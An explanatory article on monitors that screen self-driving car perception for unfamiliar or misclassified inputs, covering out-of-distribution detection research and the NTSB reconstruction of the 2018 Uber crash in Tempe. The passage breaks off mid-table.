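# When a self-driving car's perception accepts what it should reject: the safety cost of missed unfamiliar or misclassified inputs

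## How a driving system decides whether to trust what it sees

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. Its perception software uses signals from cameras and other sensors to work out what is around the car, where each object is and where it is heading. Perception relies on machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of labelled examples. No collection covers everything a car may meet on the road. When the car meets an animal or a kind of weather missing from the examples, the model still produces an answer, which may be wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed adding a monitor, a component that scores each input or answer and decides whether the rest of the car may use it. Monitors also make mistakes, and when one accepts a wrong answer, the car plans its next move using false information.

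### From the sensors to the brakes

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey of perception software, divides the driving task into sensing, perception, planning and control. Suppose a deer steps up to the edge of a country road. During sensing, the cameras record the deer as a patch of pixels, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) as a cluster of points, and radar as an echo. A detection model then draws a box around the deer and attaches a class label. Tracking links this box to the boxes from earlier moments, so that the car has one object with a history rather than separate sightings. Prediction estimates where the object will go next. The planner uses that estimate to choose a path and a speed, and control operates the steering and brakes.

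Each step builds on the output of the one before, so detection errors propagate through tracking and prediction, which Stratil and colleagues count among the weaknesses of the design. If the detector labels the deer a car, the tracker follows a stationary car, and the prediction model forecasts that it will stay put or pull out along the lane. The planner then leaves the room that a parked car needs, without allowing for the deer to leap into the road.

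The detector may also draw no box at all. It learned to separate the classes on its list from the background, so it can treat an object of any other class as background. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes how the car then underestimates the danger around it and the planner takes no evasive action. A monitor that inspects only labels cannot help here, because the missed object has no label. On *WayPOP* (2026), a benchmark that inserts unusual objects into real driving sequences from the robotaxi company Waymo, existing methods struggled to locate these objects and to track each one as the same object over time and across cameras.

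Some companies have replaced the step-by-step chain with an end-to-end system, a single model that maps raw sensor data straight to a planned path or control commands. Stratil and colleagues name Wayve and NVIDIA among its industrial users. Such a system can draw on the whole scene at once, but it lacks the explicit perception outputs that an engineer or a monitor could check. Waymo's model keeps some of these outputs. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows an encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, and a decoder that produces driving actions and predictions about other road users. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though he is not a neutral judge.

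### Why an unknown object gets a known label

Classification inside a detector is usually closed-set, meaning that developers fix the list of classes before training and the model assigns every object to one of them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so the model cannot classify the dog correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists may label a deer as a car with high confidence.

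That confidence comes out of a short calculation. For each class on the list the network computes a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With K classes and raw scores v₁ to v_K, the probability of class j is

p_j = e^(v_j) / (e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + … + e^(v_K)).

Take a classifier with only three classes, and suppose that the deer produces these invented scores:

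| Class | Raw score | e^score | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |
| Cyclist | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |

Softmax produces the output "car, 93.6%" by dividing 100% among three candidates, with nothing set aside for "none of these", so a reader could easily be misled into thinking the object is very probably a car. The division depends only on the gaps between the scores. A clear view of a real car might produce much higher scores, such as 12, 9 and 8, but the gaps are the same as the deer's, so the result is also 93.6%. If the deer's low scores indicated that it resembled nothing on the list, that information is missing from the output.

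The exponential also magnifies modest differences between scores. If the car score had been 3 instead of 5, the network would have classified the deer as a car with a probability of 66.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute the high confidence of neural networks to this property in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, compared with 86% on real digits that it misclassified.

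Their paper is also the historical starting point for addressing misclassified familiar inputs together with inputs from outside the training data. In what is now standard vocabulary, an in-distribution (ID) input is of the kind on which the developers trained the model, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data, either because its class is new or because conditions such as the weather have changed. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether the top softmax probability could expose both problems. It was misleading as a measure of confidence but useful for comparing inputs, because correctly classified familiar inputs tended to have higher top probabilities than misclassified or OOD inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection"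 and describes its method as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat.

### The monitor, its score and its threshold

Safety engineers used monitors on machines long before perception relied on neural networks. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A simple rule is enough because the laser measures distance directly. Camera pixels don't provide such a direct measurement. An emergency braking system might need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle, and no simple rule about pixel values can distinguish the two. A perception monitor therefore has to check the learned model itself, through its inputs, internal values or outputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022)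 defines the monitor's task as identifying unsafe predictions and discarding them before they can lead to catastrophe.

Many monitors reduce their evidence to one number and compare it with a threshold. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) uses an anomaly score equal to one minus the top softmax probability. If the score is below the threshold, the monitor accepts the input and passes the model's answer to the next step; otherwise it rejects the input. The deer's anomaly score is 1 − 0.936 = 0.064. With a threshold of 0.10, the monitor accepts the deer, and the driving system continues as if it were a car at the roadside. A threshold of 0.05 would reject the deer, but also every real car, cyclist and pedestrian whose top probability is 95% or lower.

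*In or Out?* (2023) describes the common research practice of choosing the threshold at which the monitor accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs, then counting how many out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs it also accepts. This fixes how many familiar inputs the monitor rejects in the test, but how much protection it provides depends on which unfamiliar objects the car meets, and nobody knows that in advance. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) applied this 95% setting to one image classifier's detector and found that it accepted about 4% of the images from one unfamiliar collection and 51% from another. They call the threshold a safety-critical design choice and argue that developers should set it without tuning it to the OOD data used in the final test.

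Rejecting an input does no good unless the car then does something different. This response, called the fallback, may be to slow down, stop or ask a remote operator for help. If there is a driver on board, the car can also warn them to take the wheel, as *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes. Ferreira and colleagues add that when the object belongs to an unknown class, the fallback should not depend on getting a better label later. Another look at the deer may change the model's answer from "car" to "cyclist", but not to "deer", because the model has no such class.

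A monitor may also check whether the car is still within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats this check as separate from the search for OOD inputs. A car built for country roads in dry weather is inside its ODD when the deer appears, so a check on location and weather finds nothing wrong, even though the deer is missing from the training data.

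### Four outcomes of one decision

The model's answer is right or wrong, and the monitor accepts or rejects it. That gives four combinations:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | The car drives on with correct information | False alarm: the car falls back without need |
| Model is wrong | Accepted error: the car acts on false information | Caught error: the car falls back with good reason |

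Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, treat accepted errors as reducing safety and false alarms as reducing availability. Availability is the system's ability to carry out its mission, which for a car is to get its passengers where they are going.

An aviation experiment by Dario and colleagues measured how often monitors accepted and rejected a runway detector's correct and incorrect answers. They ran the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of landing approaches and counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The detector erred on about 20% of the images. Per 1,000 images, three monitors working in series accepted 487 correct answers and 105 errors, and rejected 311 correct answers and 97 errors. They therefore caught slightly less than half of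 the errors, and about three in four of their rejections were false alarms. The monitors were deliberately simple, and the results may not carry over to roads, but the experiment shows that a monitor can reject many answers and still accept about half of the errors.

The table sorts inputs by whether the model gets them right. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion, under which a good monitor rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether the input is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). Much of the research literature instead sorts inputs by familiarity and evaluates only whether the monitor accepts ID inputs and rejects OOD ones.

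### What counts as "positive"

Papers that sort inputs by familiarity borrow the terms "positive" and "negative" from medical and statistical testing, but they disagree on which inputs count as positive. For Henriksson and colleagues, a true positive is an OOD input that the monitor rejects, so their false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that the monitor rejects. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, treats ID inputs as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported some of their results both ways.

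The difference is easy to overlook because papers using either convention often report the same measure, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, or FPR95. The paper that introduced ODIN reports 4.3% in one test, which is the share of unfamiliar images accepted. Henriksson and colleagues report 55.75% for ODIN in one of theirs, but that is the share of familiar images rejected. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found the same mismatch between prominent papers, some of which never state their choice. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies cite one another while switching between the two calculations without explanation. The field has still not settled on one convention. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar (ID) inputs as positive, the opposite of what Henriksson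 and colleagues do.

From here on, the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts, so ODIN's 4.3% is a miss rate. An accepted error is any wrong answer that the monitor accepts, whether the input is familiar or unfamiliar. A false alarm is the rejection of an input that the model would have handled correctly. The 55.75% only approximates a false alarm rate, because the model may have misclassified some of the familiar images that the monitor rejected.

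## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers are different things

A monitor that checks whether inputs resemble the training data can accept an ordinary image in which the model has mistaken a cyclist for a pedestrian, which passes the error on to the car. Researchers disagree about how well this resemblance predicts whether the model is correct, partly because they use one term, "out-of-distribution" (OOD), for several kinds of input.

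### Four kinds of troublesome input

Suppose a model chooses its answer from a fixed list of classes, Y. For an input x, let Ω(x) be the true class and f(x) the model's answer.

| Kind of input | Definition | Example | Can the model be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel-class input | Ω(x) is not in Y | A deer, for a model that knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians | No |
| Covariate shift | Ω(x) is in Y, but conditions differ from those in the training data | A pedestrian at night, for a model trained on daytime images | Yes |
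| Misclassified familiar input | x resembles the training data, but f(x) ≠ Ω(x) | A cyclist in ordinary daylight, labelled a pedestrian | No, by definition |
| Input outside the operational design domain (ODD) | Conditions fall outside those in the car's specification | Snow, for a car designed for dry roads | Yes, but no safety claim covers it |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift statistically as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. At night dark images become common, but a dark image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian. Weather can also cause covariate shift. So can a worn camera mounting that blurs the picture, or using a car designed for American roads in Britain, where the vehicles and road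 layouts are different.

A novel class changes the set of labels. Hodge and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. If a developer decided to class people on electric scooters as cyclists rather than pedestrians, the old images would be unchanged, but some of their labels would now be wrong.

An input can belong to more than one row of the table. A deer in thick fog is a novel-class input under changed conditions, and it may also be outside the ODD. The ODD and the training data can also differ, because engineers specify the ODD, while the training data depends on what people could collect. When Dario and colleagues compared a public collection of runway images with the ODD they had written for a landing system, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (about 64%) met it. They discarded the rest before training. Otherwise,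 the model would have treated many views as familiar that the aircraft was never meant to encounter.

Authors also differ on what "OOD" covers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for inputs from new categories, and treats finding wrong answers on familiar inputs as a separate task, misclassification detection. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work follows the narrow usage, but some authors include covariate shift because it often makes models much less accurate. A good result in OOD detection may therefore not cover covariate shifts such as fog.

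### A map of the gaps

Hodge and colleagues draw the relationships as nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains everything the car could meet. C, the ODD, is inside W, and M, the part of the ODD that the model covers, is inside C. M has holes, labelled B, where the model has failed to learn something.

They illustrate the map with a traffic-sign detector for the European market:

- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C, because nobody designed the car for roads in China.
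- A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but may be outside M. The developers intended the car to handle it and did not have enough data.
- Another European sign falls into a hole B because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and with those settings the model never learned this particular sign.

Each gap needs a different fix. More images of the rare sign would extend M, but they might not close a hole caused by the training settings. For the Chinese sign, the developers can keep the car out of China or widen the ODD and start again. Developers of a fully automated car with no limits on where it drives don't have that choice, because its ODD is the whole world and C equals W.

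Hodge and colleagues count the holes as OOD relative to the model, even though they lie inside M. Many other authors would call the unlearned sign a misclassified familiar input, since the training data contained it. The choice of term affects what one expects of a detector, because a detector that measures resemblance to the training images is unlikely to reject a sign that is among them.

### The case for a perfect detector

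Imagine that an engineer builds a detector that rejects every OOD input and accepts every familiar one. It is tempting to conclude that the perception model behind it would be safe. The conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Errors occur only on OOD inputs.
2. OOD inputs always cause errors.
3. "OOD" has a clear boundary.

If errors occurred only on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and a detector rejected exactly those inputs, no wrong answers would be accepted, which would be enough for safety alone. If OOD inputs also always caused errors, the detector would never reject a correct answer, and the car would never slow or stop unnecessarily. Without a boundary between OOD and in-distribution inputs, it is unclear what a perfect detector would have to reject.

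Guérin and colleagues put the matter in terms of two sets. One, D_ID, holds the in-distribution inputs. The other, the model scope D_f, holds the inputs that the model gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect OOD detector rejects everything outside D_ID, but a car needs a monitor that rejects everything outside D_f, a task that Guérin and colleagues call out-of-model-scope detection. The two monitors behave identically only if D_ID and D_f are the same set. This is doubtful because a second network trained on the same data would have the same D_ID but would probably make different mistakes, and so have a different D_f.

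*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) later defined the term differently. Under its definition, an input is out of model scope if the model's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its answer should depend. A lucky guess is therefore out of scope, while Guérin and colleagues would count it as in scope because it is correct.

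### Errors on familiar inputs

To test the argument, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector. They knew which images were OOD, so they could reject exactly those and count how many of the network's errors this removed. They used three collections of small labelled images as familiar data: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which show animals and everyday objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD collections. Three contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, small changes designed to fool a network. The resulting 27 OOD datasets, each tested with two network designs, gave 54 scenarios.

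Across the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, even though the detector made no mistakes in telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The errors it missed were all familiar images that the network had misclassified. The shares were lower for altered images. The detector missed the same familiar errors, but the network classified some of the altered images correctly, so there were fewer OOD errors to catch.

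The 93% also depends on the mix of images in the test. If a test has equal numbers of familiar and novel-class images, and the network misclassifies a share e of the familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector catches 1/(1 + e) of all errors. An e of 7.5% gives 93%. If only one input in 1,000 belongs to a new class, the same perfect detector catches that one error but accepts about 75 misclassified familiar inputs, so it catches little more than 1% of all errors.

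These were small image collections, and none showed driving scenes. Two studies from 2026 examine tasks closer to a self-driving car's, and both find many errors on familiar inputs.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three established OOD scores could identify unsafe images, defined as everyday photographs in which a person detector missed at least one person. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen safe one. On familiar images, the OOD scores reached between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A monitor trained on examples of missed people reached 92.9%.

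Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the images. Each monitor was then used to screen the images, with a threshold set to reject 5% of the safe ones. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the trained monitor accepted, but at most 65.5% in those accepted using OOD scores. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the OOD methods had no examples of failure to learn from. Such examples were not enough by themselves, however, because a simpler classifier that had them but had no access to the detector's internal values reached only 69.1%.

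The other study, *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), used recordings from real streets. It evaluated a lidar-based object detector within a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. In 918 of 6,019 test frames (15.25%), the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor or placed one more than three metres from its true position. The test frames came from nuScenes, the same public collection of driving scenes that supplied the monitors' training data. An OOD detector that treated all the test frames as familiar would have accepted all 918 frames with errors.

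A score based on how far a frame lay from error-free training frames gave some indication of errors, with an AUROC of 61.7%, against 70.4% for the best monitor trained on the errors themselves. Even the trained monitor was far from adequate, because to catch 95% of the frames with errors it had to flag about 76% of the frames without any. A miss in one frame is less serious than an accident, since the detector may find the same object half a second later. Still, the study is strong evidence that errors also happen when nothing strange appears on the road.

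### Correct answers on unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from novel classes always cause errors, at least in the label. Under covariate shift, however, the correct label is still one of the model's possible outputs, and the model often predicts it. In the simulation by Guérin and colleagues, the perfect OOD detector rejected many correct predictions on altered images.

Dario and colleagues, for example, tested their runway detector on images with artificial fog added at three levels of severity. In the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on about 71% of the images. An OOD monitor that compared simple properties such as brightness and saturation with those of the training images rejected about 95% of these heavy-fog images. Per 1,000 of them, the monitor caught 281 of the detector's 293 errors but also rejected 666 correct answers.

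Researchers disagree about whether to reject such inputs at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that under mild changes, such as a noisier image, users may prefer a model that still works to one that only reports the change. These aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images, a common way to improve OOD detection, its accuracy under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) responds to calls for models to handle every covariate shift by arguing that some shifts make the task ill-posed. If mud covers the lens, a pedestrian in front of the car is still there but no longer visible in the image, so rejection is the right response. In both situations, the decision to reject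 depends on whether the model can still give a reliable answer, which the presence of a shift alone does not determine.

Unfamiliarity and error are nevertheless linked, including on roads. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, used large general-purpose vision models to score street scenes by their resemblance to a set of training images. They then filtered out the least familiar scenes and ran segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, on the rest. Segmentation improved as the filter became stricter. The score used no information about the segmentation models, so unfamiliar scenes must have been harder on average. This average is good evidence that an OOD detector helps, but it does not show that the rejected scenes all contained errors or that the accepted ones were free of them.

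### Where unfamiliarity begins

Guérin and colleagues show the trouble with the boundary by making photographs brighter in steps. The network's accuracy on CIFAR10 falls as follows:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

At a brightness factor of 2, the images are plainly brighter than the training data, but the network still classifies four out of five correctly. At a factor of 4, it is usually wrong. These results don't determine the brightness at which images become out-of-distribution (OOD), so whoever builds the test has to choose a cutoff, and the detector's measured performance depends on that choice. At extreme brightness, even the true label becomes doubtful, because a photograph of a dog may be so overexposed that nobody can recognize the dog.

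Having people decide which images are OOD does not remove the difficulty. One team built an OOD collection from images that two human annotators had independently labelled as OOD. Guérin and colleagues object that images that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for a network, and that the procedure leaves out unclear cases. They consider a more precise definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition can be used to detect that a model has been getting worse over a week of driving, but the car cannot use it to decide what to do with a single image, because accuracy is a property of a set.

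New classes are easier to identify, since engineers can compare an object with the model's list of classes. For out-of-model-scope detection, they only have to check whether the model's answer matches the label on a labelled image, so they don't need to decide whether the image is unfamiliar.

### What can be said for OOD detection

Novel classes support the case for OOD detection because rejecting them never discards a correct label. In the simulation, every image of a new class that the perfect detector rejected was indeed misclassified. For these inputs, being OOD is an exact proxy for being wrong. The error may still be harmless, for instance if a car labels an unknown type of delivery vehicle a truck and keeps the right distance.

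This defence works for an ideal detector but less well for existing ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and a standard detector using its internal features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detection methods and found that none could reject a large share of new-class images without also rejecting many familiar objects that the model had classified correctly under changed conditions. A detector strict enough to reject the deer may therefore also reject many correctly labelled pedestrians in the rain.

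A more serious reply is that a monitor trained on past errors may miss errors that nobody has foreseen, because researchers can check the model's answers only on images they have already collected and labelled. An OOD detector, by contrast, needs no examples of failure.

The evidence partly supports this reply. In tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, the AUROC of their trained monitor fell from 92.9% on ordinary photographs to 80.3% on cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unusual images. Two of the three OOD scores improved, to 66.2% and 68.9%. The trained monitor was still ahead on average, but on sketches the detector found more of the people in images accepted by an OOD score than in those accepted by the trained monitor. In heavy fog added by Dario and colleagues, the OOD monitor did much better, catching 281 of the 293 errors per 1,000 images, compared with 80 for their out-of-model-scope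 monitor, which inspected the runway detector's internal values. Dario and colleagues suggest that whatever disturbs the model also disturbs a monitor of this kind.

Part of the dispute disappears because Guérin and colleagues define out-of-model-scope detection as a way to judge monitors, not a way to build them. Most existing OOD detectors can be judged this way without modification. When the researchers compared six monitors under both the OOD and out-of-model-scope criteria, the rankings differed. A method called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD images, so an engineer who relied on the OOD ranking could have passed over the most cautious monitor. The out-of-model-scope criterion also suggests leaving images that the network misclassifies out of the monitor's training data, since it makes little sense to present them as examples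 of safe input. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with no visible loss of precision.

Engineers can also combine both kinds of monitor, but this causes more false alarms. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each input an OOD score, which measures whether the input is familiar, and a confidence score, which measures whether the label can be trusted. The system accepts only answers that pass both thresholds. In their tests on CIFAR100 they used the F1 score, which rewards a system for accepting many correct answers and few wrong ones. Adding an OOD score to the top softmax probability raised F1 from 57.0 to as much as 59.2 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones. When the two were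 similar, F1 rose from 67.4 to 67.7 at most. These gains are optimistic because the researchers picked the best thresholds after seeing the test data. Unforeseen inputs are a problem for combined monitors too. When the researchers set the thresholds with one collection of unfamiliar images and tested on another, F1 was 26.0, although the best thresholds for the new collection would have given 31.9.

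*TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that changed conditions make known and new classes harder to tell apart, so the kinds of input in the table above can interfere with one another.

### Three cases to sort

Some situations on the road are hard to categorize. It helps to ask whether the model's list of classes includes the correct one, whether the training data contained anything similar, and which part of the driving system made the mistake.

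A model trained to recognise pedestrians and cyclists might encounter a person walking beside a bicycle. If the developers' labelling rules define a cyclist as someone riding, the right answer is "pedestrian". The class is then known but the arrangement is rare, much like the traffic sign with too few training images. If the rules don't cover this case, there is no agreed answer, so neither label can be counted as an error. The car still has to act, and the label "cyclist" could lead it to predict much faster movement across the lane.

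A tow truck is pulling another truck that faces backwards. The classifier correctly labels the towed vehicle a truck and may also correctly estimate which way it faces. The prediction model then predicts that it will drive in that direction, towards the car behind. A monitor that checks labels should accept this input, because the label is right. The input is within the classifier's scope but outside the prediction model's, and a single verdict on the whole perception system would hide this difference.

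The last case is a pedestrian printed on a billboard. The detector draws a box around the figure because it looks like the pedestrians in the training data, and an OOD detector that compares that patch of the image with the same data may find nothing unusual. "Billboard" is probably not one of the model's classes, which would make this a novel-class input. But the model could have handled the billboard correctly by drawing no box and treating it as background, which would have been dangerous in the deer case. Whether the printed pedestrian is a novel class or an ordinary misclassification therefore depends on whether "background" counts as one of the model's possible answers. Under either definition, lidar could show that the figure isn't a real person, since it would measure a flat surface.

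## What accepted errors have cost on public roads

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators obtained a log of how the car's software had classified her during the last 5.6 seconds before impact, so the steps from perception error to death are known in unusual detail. The main public records of later failures by the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo are short recall filings that the companies wrote themselves.

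In most of these cases, the car in effect accepted an error, because wrong information reached the planner and the car acted on it. However, none of the documents describes a monitor of the kind introduced earlier.

### How an error becomes an impact

A wrong label, like that of the deer taken for a parked car, is dangerous because the self-driving car uses the label to predict where the object will go. If the predicted path stays clear of the car's own, the planner does not brake for the object until its position differs from the prediction, which leaves less distance to stop.

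Two formulas show what the lost road costs. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with a constant deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

d = v² / (2a).

If an obstacle is only a distance s away, and s is less than d, the car hits it at

v_impact = √(v² − 2as).

A car moving at 44 mph travels about 65 feet during each second that braking is delayed. Once it brakes, it loses less speed over the first half of its stopping distance than over the second, so it is still moving at 31 mph at the halfway point. Starting to brake a few dozen feet too late can therefore turn a near miss into a severe collision.

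### The changing labels in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and cameras. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph on a dry, streetlit road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The pedestrian was crossing from the median at a point with no crosswalk.

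Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of moving along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

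The log shows how these rules worked on the pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
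| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly in its path |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her earlier positions, it assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it never predicted that she would be in the SUV's path. At that point it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible.

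Labelling the pedestrian correctly would have solved only part of the problem. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software was not designed to account for jaywalkers, so it did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continuously labelled that person a pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe. Jaywalkers were foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

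The label "other" resembles a rejection by a monitor, because it meant that the object fitted none of the known classes. The software assumed that such an object would stay where it was, which is safe for a fallen branch but dangerous for a person or an animal. The repeated switching was also a warning that at least some of the labels were wrong, since an object does not change from a vehicle to something unknown and back within about a second. Nothing in the design, as the NTSB describes it, made the car slow down in response.

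### A delay to avoid false alarms

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a rate of change of deceleration (jerk) of more than 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no sound or light alerted her. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

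After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the delay ended and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV had slowed from 44 mph to 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian, mostly because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction.

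Uber's system thus delayed hard braking but passed the labels that made the road seem clear to prediction without a comparable delay. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be technically reasonable in a system under development, since such systems produce false alarms. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only reduce the force of a crash, and that Uber had too few other safeguards.

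### The operator and the missing safeguards

One of those safeguards was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the SUV struck the pedestrian and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it. While the SUV was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone.

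The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of operators, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. Another was the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Research on automation shows that people are poor at watching for failures and get worse as failures become rarer, which is a reason not to attribute the crash to the operator alone. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also gone from two people per car to one.

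The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not built to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The SUV avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

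The perception errors used up most of the available time, but they did not make the death inevitable. The systems that might have made up for the errors were switched off, and the people who might have done so were not paying attention.

### What earlier braking would have achieved

The NTSB's figures are detailed enough to calculate how much time the wrong predictions cost. Police tests found that the SUV could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 m/s². At 3.9 seconds before impact it was travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20.0 m/s, so its stopping distance under full braking was

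20.0² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 22 metres, or 73 feet.

It was then about 243 feet from the point of impact.

Uber's software could not brake this hard. Under its jerk limit, deceleration took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s², and the car would have covered about 84 feet in that time. The last column below accounts for both the jerk limit and the maximum deceleration.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance left | Stopping distance at full braking | Stopping distance within Uber's limits |
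|---|---|---|---|---|
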